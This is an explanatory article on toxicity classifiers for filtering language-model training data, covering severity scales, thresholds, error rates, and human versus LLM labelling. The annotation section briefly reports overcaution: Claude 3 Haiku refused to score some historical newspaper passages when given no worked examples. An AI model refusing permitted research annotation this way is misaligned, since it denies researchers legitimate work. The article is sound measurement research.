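# Toxicity classifiers for language-model training data: severity scales, thresholds and measurement limits

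## What a toxicity classifier does to a training corpus

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text one or more scores for toxicity, meaning hateful, demeaning, abusive or violent content as defined by the classifier's own labelling rules. News sites use these classifiers to moderate reader comments. Language-model developers run them over a pretraining corpus, the large body of text a model learns from before any tuning for behaviour, to help decide which text to train on.

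Most of that text comes from the web. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the usual steps: collect the sources, remove duplicates and broken documents, select for quality, then decide how often the model will see each source. Web pages supplied 889 billion of the roughly 1.2 trillion English tokens in its corpus (a token is a word or part of one). The usual supplier is Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month. A snapshot is too large for anyone to read; the one from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched that snapshot for hate speech and sexual content, but they had the hardware for only 1% of its files, which came to 5.8 million pages.

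The common reason to look for toxic text in a training corpus is that a language model learns to continue text the way its training text continues, and some of that text is vile. *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* (Vanian, 2020), published in *Fortune*, says that pretrained models "are prone to generating racist, sexist, or otherwise toxic language". The reasoning is that a model that has never read a slur should be less likely to write one. Luccioni and Viviano concede that the right behaviour depends on the application. A model that helps moderators find abuse, for example, needs to be able to recognise it.

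### Three kinds of filter

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts most toxicity filters in use into lists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers.

A blocklist can filter out pages by their web address before any program examines the text. Corpus builders usually use the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access. Both people and robots add to it, and *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), a paper on the multilingual corpus OSCAR, put its adult section at about 3.7 million records. Filtering by address takes little computation and removes pornography tolerably well, but it misses racist comments on a recipe page because recipe sites aren't on the list. It also catches harmless sites, so *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, attaches the UT1 labels to its pages and lets users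 decide which to delete.

Word lists filter pages by their text, but only by checking whether particular words appear. The best known is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company wrote to keep embarrassing terms out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives its test, a reasonable one for a search box: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used the list to filter C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which they built to train Google's T5 model. They discarded every page that contained any word on the list. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, later hosted a copy of C4 without this one filter, so anyone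 can check what the list removed.

A classifier scores a passage as a whole. Its developers train it on many labelled examples, and it then scores unlabelled text. Parmar and colleagues trained theirs on only a small set of labelled web documents, then ran it over more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. In principle, a classifier can also distinguish a slur in an insult from the same slur in a dictionary entry, which no word list can do.

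Celadon is an open classifier that Arnett and colleagues built for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, much of it from old books and newspapers. It scores each text in five categories (race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, violence) on four levels from 0 to 3.

### One paragraph, from page to verdict

Suppose a library has scanned a newspaper from 1890, and one paragraph reports a brawl between dock workers, with a sour remark about the nationality of the men who started it.

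A program first cuts the paragraph out of the page, because a classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. Google's Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity classifier of the past decade, scored only the first 501 characters of its input, so a slur at character 600 would not have affected the score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API's published documentation left out this limit.

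Celadon then scores the paragraph. It might return 1 for violence, 1 for race and origin, and 0 for everything else, for a total of 2 out of 15. The developer has set a threshold, the score (or rule over several scores) at which a text gets different treatment. For the developer's purposes, this paragraph is toxic if the threshold is a total of 2, but not if it is 3. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the same design in 2025 to filter for dangerous knowledge instead of toxicity. Its researchers scored every document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and found that moving the threshold traded safety against usefulness.

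Developers decide separately what to do with a flagged paragraph. They can delete it, which is what most people mean by filtering, or keep it and attach a label. For part of PaLM 2's training data, Google turned Perspective scores into control tokens, which are markers attached to the text that indicate how toxic it is. For Common Corpus, Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic texts with a content warning and having a language model rewrite the worst ones in "detoxified" form before returning them to the corpus. Their motive is practical, because public-domain text is scarce compared with web text and a developer who deletes freely will soon run short.

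### Counting the mistakes

Any of these filters will produce both false positives, which are harmless texts that it flags, and false negatives, which are toxic texts that it misses. The following counts are invented and assume a corpus of 10,000 paragraphs.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

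Prevalence is the true share of toxic texts, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flags: 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic: 160 of 650, or about 25%. The filter wrongly flags only one harmless text in twenty, but harmless texts are so much more common that it would still throw out about three of them for every toxic one. The share of texts flagged (6.5%) is also a poor estimate of prevalence, since it is more than three times as high.

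Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the corpus. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 1.25 million comments from news sites, of which human raters had called 7.6% toxic. If 10,000 paragraphs had that prevalence, the imaginary filter, with the same error rates, would flag 608 toxic paragraphs and 462 harmless ones. Its precision would rise to 57%.

Real errors also cluster in certain kinds of text, which a single error rate hides. When Yue and Vance had the language model Claude Haiku label the news comments, it flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. Parmar and colleagues found a different cluster in web text, among documents on sensitive subjects. These documents scored high for toxicity, but the category also had one of the largest shares of high-quality writing, mostly news reports on topics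 such as war and protest.

All these measures depend on knowing which texts are toxic. In practice, human labels serve as a proxy for the truth, and people can disagree widely with a filter. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two recruited annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that four common filters flagged, though the sample was weighted towards disputed cases.

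### Perspective and the open classifiers

Most toxicity classifiers trace back to a dataset of comments by Wikipedia editors. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed its early work on toxicity with the Wikimedia Foundation. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, 5,000 crowd workers rated about 160,000 comments from the talk pages where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw used these ratings in a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle. A second competition used about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that shut down in 2017, and a third was for multilingual models. The copy of the first dataset distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, each labelled toxic or not toxic according to the majority of its raters.

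Perspective opened in 2017 as a free service that gave short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1, eventually in 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and it became the standard tool for both researchers and publishers. Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study it, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data. The scores were harder to interpret than they looked because Jigsaw had normalised them against a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real corpus. A score of 0.7 therefore measured neither the severity of a text nor the share of readers who would object to it.

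Perspective's score for a given text could also change, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The count of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text was the same. A developer who filtered a corpus with Perspective one year could not count on reproducing the result the next.

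Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026, and accepted requests for access until February 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company offers no help with migration and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The dataset preserves a record of Perspective's behaviour but cannot be used to score new text.

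Developers had already begun to move to classifiers that they could download and run themselves. Detoxify, the most widely used of these, was trained on data from the three Jigsaw competitions. Dolma, an open English corpus, was cleaned with a small, fast classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments from the first competition. Open weights solve the reproducibility problem, but these classifiers still rely on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and its source material, rude online comments. Arnett and colleagues found that an existing web-text classifier generalised very poorly to Common Corpus. They therefore labelled two million samples of mostly historical text and trained a new classifier, Celadon, on part of them.

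### What developers disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models, most of them found through six public leaderboards, and groups the models by how their developers kept harmful text out of the training data. Four entries used toxicity classifiers (Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning, and OLMo with its Dolma corpus), three used word lists and similar rules (T5, Falcon and Gemma again), and one, Falcon, used lists of web addresses. Some developers trained only on reputable sources such as Wikipedia, or declared a general safety policy. The largest group, with ten entries, is "not mentioned", including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

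These counts are rough because Stranisci and Hardmeier usually list only the latest release of each model family, and the newest models in their table date from late 2024. Their categories also depend on what developers chose to report. Arnett and colleagues name Llama 3 as a case of address filtering, while Stranisci and Hardmeier file it under safety policy. The two papers also link Gopher, an older DeepMind model, to different tools, Google SafeSearch in one and Perspective in the other. If specialists reach different answers from these reports, the reports are too unclear. The Gemma report is typical in disclosing only that its developers used "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Filtering was once easier to check because C4 was released in both filtered and unfiltered form. Dolma is one of the few recent corpora that are comparably open.

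The missing detail matters more because the filters are not interchangeable. The preprint of *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven of them on sentences and documents that mention a named person, taken from samples of Common Crawl. The Shutterstock word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin, and matched mostly on sexual vocabulary. Hatebase, a second word list, targets racist and misogynist language, and its five most frequent matches included "slave" and, for no obvious reason, "married to". General quality filters were no substitute for either list. One that favoured text resembling Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

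Each classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions, but they didn't all remove the same ones. At the thresholds tested, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, an open tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers could therefore truthfully report that they ran a toxicity classifier over the same web pages, even if they removed largely different sentences.

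## The scales: categories and levels of severity

Two toxicity classifiers can score the same sentence differently because one of them is wrong or because their scores measure different things. Each classifier has its own scale, made up of the categories it scores and the values it can return, and its scores are hard to interpret without the definitions of those values.

### Celadon's categories and levels

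PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier*, the page that accompanies the released model, defines the five categories. (PleIAs is the Paris company where the developers built it.)

- **Race and origin:** racism, and bias about someone's country, region or immigration status.
- **Gender and sexuality:** sexism, misogyny, homophobia, transphobia and sexual harassment.
- **Religion:** any bias or stereotype about someone's religion.
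- **Ability:** bias about what someone's body or mind can or can't do.
- **Violence and abuse:** violence told in excessive detail, threats, and incitement.

Arnett and colleagues use the same definitions of levels 0 to 3 for all five categories. A text at level 0 may mention a stereotype or a violent act, but objectively and without promoting either. At level 1, it implies a biased belief or hints at violence. At level 2, it states a biased belief clearly, but without much aggression and without trying to spread it. Level 3 covers open promotion of hatred, claims that one group is superior, arguments for taking away a group's rights, calls for violence, and text that describes a stereotype "persuasively".

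The sentences below are invented, as are the hill people, and the grades follow the wording of the definitions.

| Sentence | Category | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 1880s, many townspeople thought hill people were lazy. | Race and origin | 0 | Reports a stereotype without endorsing it |
| The new clerk is from the hills, but he works hard. | Race and origin | 1 | "But" implies that hill people usually don't |
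| Hill people are lazy. | Race and origin | 2 | States the belief and stops there |
| Hill people are lazy, and the town should not let them vote. | Race and origin | 3 | Argues for taking away their rights |
| It would be a shame if the innkeeper had an accident on the way home. | Violence and abuse | 1 | Hints at violence without calling for it |

The levels mostly track how openly a text expresses toxic content rather than how much harm it might do. For example, the remark about the innkeeper is a threat, but it gets a lower number than a blunt but petty stereotype.

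The wording fits violence badly in other ways. The definition of level 2 mentions only biased beliefs, so annotators have no description of level 2 violence. Even so, 10.7% of the samples used to train Celadon have that grade. The category includes graphic description, but none of the four levels mentions it. A gruesome but impartial report of a railway accident therefore belongs to the violence category and scores 0. The category also includes threats and incitement, so a developer can't tell from a high violence score whether the text is a war memoir or a call to riot.

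Arnett and colleagues also used a different definition of violence in the prompt for the language model that labelled their data. That definition covers text that "uncritically describes or promotes" violent behaviour, particularly against marginalised groups, and doesn't mention graphic detail. The prompt also has separate scores for race and origin, which the released classifier, Celadon, merges into one. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper paragraph about the Osage people, human annotators gave 3 for race and 2 for origin.

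### Neutral mentions, slurs and missing categories

Neutral mentions belong at level 0, so a corpus in which every paragraph scored 0 could still contain many stereotypes and killings, as long as the writers only reported them. This rule suits a collection of old newspapers, but the human gradings suggest that it is hard to follow. The annotators gave a plain account of a child's death a 1 for violence, while noting that the text was not toxic and did not promote violence. They gave a paragraph about labour in the American South a 2 for race, although they described it as objective in their note. They gave a 0 for violence to a report of a shop brawl in which one man knocks out two others with a hammer.

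Level 3 is also broad. A newspaper column that recommends exercises to keep women slender got a 3 for gender because the annotators thought it tied a woman's value to her appearance. The score is defensible under the clause about persuasive stereotypes, but it puts the column at the same level as a text that incites hatred of women.

Slurs don't count towards any level. The annotators disregarded offensive words, and the language model was prompted to look for implicit bias and to judge texts "not based on the amount of vulgar language used". The aim was to avoid the main fault of word lists, which is that they ignore context. One newspaper item in the sample uses an outdated and now offensive word for a Chinese man but scored 0 because it expresses no hostile idea about him. A developer who wants a corpus without slurs would need a word list as well as Celadon.

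Celadon has no category for sexual content or for personal data such as home addresses and medical records. An explicit text can score under gender if it demeans or objectifies someone, but not for being pornographic. Filters for training data commonly lack a category for personal data. Stranisci and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that four such filters, not including Celadon, had let through. They tested the sentences with guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it replies. Meta's Llama Guard put 33.9% of the sentences it flagged as unsafe in its privacy category.

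### Why four levels

Many classifiers output a yes/no label or a score between 0 and 1, and Arnett and colleagues considered both. They rejected the yes/no label because it missed nuances in their historical texts. They rejected the continuous score because they were relying on a language model for most of the labelling and thought such a score "impossible to curate using LLM annotators". A model can compare a text with four written descriptions, but no written description distinguishes a score of 0.61 from one of 0.64.

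They also believed that more than four levels would be hard to explain to a model. They based this on judgement rather than experiment, and developers of other scales have judged differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to give web text a "safety score" from 0 to 5 and a brief reason, such as "terrorism" or "financial advice". Despite the name, higher scores are worse, and they treat 4 and 5 as significantly harmful. They use one number for all kinds of harm, so a reader needs the reason to know what kind of harm a 4 refers to.

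### What the numbers mean on other scales

Perspective's developers meant its score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how widely people would agree that a comment is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service's documentation, which a user quotes in a question on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" with a score of 0.8 and explains that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. On this reading, a mild insult that everyone recognises should score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Perspective offers a separate score for "severe toxicity".

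The score does not support the share-of-readers interpretation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters did not match the published definition: raters could count a comment as toxic for either rudeness or its likely effect on the discussion, whereas the definition requires both. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a test set that was half toxic, so a given score indicates a lower probability of toxicity in a corpus where toxic texts are rarer. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in such a test set are toxic, which gives odds of 4 to 1. In a corpus where only 2% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score corresponds to odds of 8 to 98, which means only about 7.5% of the texts with that score would be toxic.

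*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) instead grades web pages by their purpose. It labels them safe, topical or toxic in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally or helpfully, while a toxic page promotes the harm. For instance, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, and a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic. Celadon would put neutral discussion at level 0, together with text unrelated to harm. This would leave a lot of text unmarked, since Mendu and colleagues found that topical content made up 3.4% to 10.6% of the web corpora they examined, compared with 2.1% to 4.1% for toxic content.

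The distinction is useful but hard to automate for hate. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, and tested it against labels from a language model. Its precision for toxic pages was 92% in the sexual category and 59% for hate and violence. Most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" means that the harm depends on context, or that different applications would reasonably disagree about it. Examples of this label were scarce, so the developers used models to assign it. They split their training data into two halves and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it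 had not seen, and texts on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. The label therefore marks texts near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, and is not evidence that people disagreed about them.

Users of Qwen3Guard can treat texts labelled "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and neither mode is generally better. Qwen Team tested both using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat test set, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, which has different labelling rules. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe in their main analysis, which is legitimate but raises the number of texts that Qwen3Guard appears to classify as unsafe.

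Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service has the longest scale in this group, grading hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm from 0 to 7. The number is meant to reflect how severe the consequences of showing the content to someone would be. For hate, level 3 covers prejudice and stereotypes, level 4 direct insults and slurs, level 5 dehumanisation, level 6 calls for action against a group, and level 7 text that could lead to hate crimes.

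Level 2 of Microsoft's full scale is unusual because it includes positive descriptions of identity groups and statements in their defence. Microsoft also offers a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels, so 2 and 3 both become 2. Users of the shorter scale can't tell from a score of 2 whether a text defends a group or disparages it.

These differences can reverse a decision about the same text. In a related set of definitions with four named levels (safe, low, medium and high), Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium for violence, even when the writer does not endorse genocide. It rates a slur in a dictionary or a direct quotation as low. Under Celadon's definitions, a neutral history lesson about genocide would score 0, and Mendu and colleagues would call it topical. Rescaling 0–3 to 0–7 cannot convert one scale into another, because the definitions differ on which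 texts belong above the lowest level.

### Ranks and distances

An ordinal scale ranks things but does not measure the distance between them. In a race, for example, the runner in first place may finish one second ahead of the runner in second, who may finish ten minutes ahead of the runner in third. An interval scale has equal steps. On a thermometer, the rise from 10 to 11 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 21.

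Celadon's levels are ordinal. Averaging them treats the step from a neutral mention to an implied bias (0 to 1) as equal to the step from a stated bias to the promotion of hatred (2 to 3), though nothing in the definitions shows that the two steps are equal.

Averaging severity levels assumes that the levels are equally spaced, and this assumption can decide whether two batches of text appear equally toxic. In an imaginary example, two batches of 100 paragraphs are scored in one category. Batch A has 30 paragraphs at level 1 and the rest at 0, while batch B has 10 at level 3 and the rest at 0. Both average 0.3. But the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 only stand for ranks. Nobody has measured the spacing between them, and 0, 1, 3 and 9 would put the paragraphs in the same order. With those numbers, batch A still averages 0.3, but batch B averages 0.9.

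Celadon's total score also relies on the assumption that a level in one category is as serious as a level in any other. A paragraph that scores 1 in three categories has a total of 3, the same as a paragraph that scores 3 for violence alone. Arnett and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the single 3 as more serious in their rule for sorting texts.

The share of paragraphs at level 2 or above in one category depends only on the order of the levels, so the steps between levels don't need to be equal. Maini and colleagues scored their texts with two classifiers and kept the higher score to miss fewer unsafe texts. This doesn't require equal steps either, but both classifiers must use the scale in the same way.

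Some labels may not have a meaningful order. Mendu and colleagues classify pages as safe, topical or toxic. A page on suicide prevention is topical, but it is not a milder form of promoting suicide. Coding the three labels as 0, 1 and 2 and reporting the mean would therefore make no sense.

### Building an interval scale

One remedy is to calculate the distances between severity levels from many graded answers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this for comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Their raters graded each comment on ten ordinal components of hate speech, including insult, disrespect, violence and genocide. The researchers then combined the answers using item response theory, a family of methods used in educational testing that can estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty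 from the same answers.

Their model compares the probability *p* that a rater chooses grade *k* with the probability of the grade just below it:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the comment's hate score, *δ* is the difficulty of scoring high on that component, *α* is the rater's reluctance to give high grades, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of reaching grade *k* from the grade below. If *θ* rises by 1, the odds of grade *k* rather than the grade below multiply by about 2.7. This holds for every component and rater, and from any starting point on the scale, so equal steps in *θ* have equal meaning. That equality comes from the model, so it is reliable only to the extent that the model fits the raters' answers.

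Because *α* adjusts for strictness, a good rater has to be consistent but need not agree with other raters about a comment. The scale also has negative values for supportive speech, whereas Celadon's scale gives 0 to both a defence of a minority and a shopping list. Kennedy and colleagues planned eight bands, from supportive speech and counterspeech through neutral text to bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The reliability of their scores was 94%, enough to distinguish five or six bands but not eight.

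The toxicity score from Jigsaw's Perspective had a correlation of 0.66 with the new hate score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perspective's "identity attack" score sounds closer to hate speech, but its correlation was only 0.42. The best model that Kennedy and colleagues trained to measure the severity of hate speech reached 0.84. Some gap is expected, because Jigsaw didn't design its scores for that purpose.

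Kennedy and colleagues also show how to avoid Arnett and colleagues' objection to continuous scores. The raters in Kennedy's study chose among described grades, as Celadon's annotators did, and the researchers calculated the continuous score from those choices, so no rater had to produce a decimal.

Estimating each rater's strictness was expensive because the researchers had to link all the raters through shared comments. Four raters read each new comment, and every rater also graded six comments from a shared reference set. Covering 50,070 comments took 11,143 raters, who each graded 26 comments for $7, or about $78,000 in total. At the same rate, the two million samples that Arnett and colleagues labelled would require about 400,000 raters and $2.8 million. Raters would also need more time per sample, because a chunk of an old newspaper takes longer to read than a tweet.

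More funding would not fix Celadon's total score either. The ten components all tend to rise together, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.93, so it is reasonable to treat them as signs of one underlying quantity. Celadon's categories, such as religious bias and graphic violence, have no such obvious connection. Each category could in principle have its own interval scale, but someone would still have to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another.

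## Who supplies the labels: human raters and language models

A classifier learns its scale from labelled examples, so its scores depend on who labelled them and how. Celadon was trained on ToxicCommons, a set of two million passages that Arnett and colleagues labelled with a language model. People labelled only about 15 passages, which the developers used to refine the labelling instructions and choose the language model.

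### The human labels

Arnett and colleagues report 15 passages, but their appendix contains 17, all from old American newspapers. The annotators scored ten texts independently before agreeing on a common set of scores. The developers don't report how many annotators took part, who they were, or how often their independent scores matched.

There are too few passages to cover the scale. Five categories with three levels above 0 make 15 combinations, and eight have no example. No passage scores above 0 for religion or ability, so the set can't show whether a model would miss religious hatred or contempt for disabled people. All the passages are in English, although three quarters of the two million samples are in other languages.

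The human scores also contain mistakes. For three passages, the annotators' notes discuss an offensive word for a Chinese man that none of them contains, apparently because someone copied the note from another passage. One of the three, about tramps who "do not hesitate at murder", scored 0 for origin, while a different passage, in which tramps rob a farmer, scored 1 because it might encourage a stereotype about homeless people. The report of a shop brawl has an origin score of 0 in one appendix and 2 in another.

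Even 15 correct labels out of 15 would be weak evidence that a model is accurate. A model that mislabels 18% of passages in some category would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 15 right. Across two million samples, that error rate would produce 360,000 wrong labels in that category. The developers also refined their prompt on the same passages they used to judge the models, which makes a good match easier to achieve. By comparison, the hate-speech scale of Kennedy and colleagues is based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026).

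### Choosing a language model

An LLM annotator is a large language model that labels texts in place of human raters. Arnett and colleagues define the categories and levels in their prompt, then ask the model for a score followed by a reason in each category. Because these models write from left to right, the reason can't have influenced the score and is best read as a justification after the fact.

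The developers compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tried each model with the instructions alone, then with one, two or three worked examples in the prompt. Their appendix gives the results for two passages, one about labour in the American South and the other about the shop brawl.

| Labeller | Worked examples | Labour: race | Brawl: race | Brawl: origin | Brawl: violence |
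|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 3 | refused | refused | refused |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Claude refused to answer more often than the other models, and when it did answer, it often gave a 3 where the human annotators had not. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to score below the humans. Arnett and colleagues chose Llama because they found it "well-aligned with human annotations" and because anyone can download it and repeat the labelling. The second reason is sound, but the first overstates the agreement, since Llama scored the brawl well above the human labels in all three columns.

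Here, worked examples mostly raised scores, even for passages that didn't warrant it, although their purpose is to show a model where one level ends and the next begins. Llama matched the human score for the labour passage without examples, but gave it a 3 after just one. The examples did get Claude to score the brawl passage. Arnett and colleagues don't explain why scores rose. Perhaps toxic examples make a model more likely to rate the next passage as toxic, but they didn't test this.

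### Two million machine labels

PleIAs' *Detoxifying the Commons* names the chosen model as Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest in its family, with about eight billion parameters. The model labelled samples from 13 collections in nine languages. The collections of American newspapers, American books, French newspapers and French books supplied 250,000 samples each, and an Italian collection 200,000. The other eight, in German, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin, supplied 100,000 each.

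Llama gave most samples a 0 in every category. Violence had the highest share of scores above 0, and the share in other categories was generally under 5%. Arnett and colleagues note that all the models they tried reacted strongly to any description of a violent event, so some of the samples with violence scores above 0 are probably ordinary news.

Some of the developers' published examples of texts that scored 3 are odd. Llama gave a 3 for gender to a tract demanding that the state free women held in convents, and its explanation described the women as prisoners who want to leave jail and marry. It gave a 3 for violence to a story about police trying to stop a bomb plot. The developers list that story as a newspaper text from their public-domain collection, but it mentions social media. Another example contains a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model evidently wrote parts of these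 samples, possibly during automatic correction of errors from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text.

Human raters could hardly have labelled all two million samples. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid people $1 to rate 20 short comments and answer a survey. The task took a median of 13 minutes. At that rate, five ratings per sample would cost $500,000 and take over 100,000 hours, and the raters would earn less than $5 an hour. Llama labelled 100,000 samples in 3.4 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, so the whole set would take less than three days. A developer who changes a definition can also rerun the model instead of paying people to rate the samples again.

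Machine labelling also spares people from reading hateful text for weeks. Arnett and colleagues cite this benefit and admit they couldn't afford to have people verify the labels. They describe the risk as "slightly less accurate annotations", but about 15 passages are too few to show that the loss of accuracy is slight.

Other researchers have found LLM annotators useful but inconsistent. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reviews studies in which LLMs produced better labels than crowd workers, and others in which the results depended heavily on the model and prompt. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model's labels matched human ones for 86.4% of 7,838 texts. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful, but only 270 hateful texts as harmless. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla texts and found that small changes in prompt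 wording could change the labels. Llama was probably trained on far more French and German than Bangla, but Arnett and colleagues had no human labels in French or German to check its labels against.

### When people disagree

These comparisons treat the human label as correct, although people often disagree about the same text. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on five grades from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment had five raters, and all five chose the same grade for only 15% of the comments. Almost all of those comments were harmless. The researchers deliberately included many comments they expected people to dispute, so a random sample would show less disagreement.

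The raters agreed even less about the kind of harm, such as an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. All five chose the same set of labels for only 0.4% of the comments they all called toxic. They could choose several labels per comment, which makes an exact match less likely, but the low agreement is still a reason for caution about classifiers like Celadon that score each category separately.

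Some of the disagreement was related to raters' identities, experiences and beliefs. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with other raters. If other raters flagged 30% of comments, LGBTQ+ raters would flag about 41%. The odds were also higher for raters who had been targets of toxic content (1.48 times) and for those who considered religion very important compared with those who considered it unimportant (1.84 times). Raters who had witnessed toxic content online had lower odds (0.78 times), perhaps because they had grown used to it.

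*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to content about Asian people, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so a developer can't correct outsiders' ratings by moving them all in the same direction. Asking only members doesn't settle how toxic a text is either, because they disagree among themselves. For this reason, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns against reducing the question to insiders against outsiders.

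When raters disagree, the "true" level of a text is hard to determine. Five raters graded a tweet in Kumar and colleagues' data that called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day". Two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. The tweet could defensibly be labeled "moderately toxic" by the median grade, "very toxic" by the highest grade, or "toxic" by a yes/no majority, though the majority label hides one rater's disagreement.

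How to treat disagreement between raters depends on what the labels are for. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, where raters apply one shared rule, from descriptive guidelines, where they use their own judgement. With a shared rule, a single correct label makes sense, and disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. If the aim is to record what people think, the spread of answers is the result, and a single label discards it. Of the surveyed datasets, 48 used a simple majority and nine dropped the disputed texts. More than half did not report who the raters were.

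ToxicCommons follows the prescriptive approach, with written levels and one agreed score per passage. Under this approach, the annotators' different scores for tramps are errors, not differences of opinion. A developer could fix them by clarifying the rule, but would need many more than 15 passages to find where it is unclear.

### The "you" study

Ordinary disagreement produces labeling errors in both directions, so some of them cancel out over a large corpus. Errors don't cancel out when a language model makes the same mistake two million times. Yue and Vance found a clear case of such a mistake in October 2026. Several people had rated each of their 1.25 million news comments without seeing the comment it replied to, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Yue and Vance then asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question. It is a much newer model than the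 one Arnett and colleagues tried.

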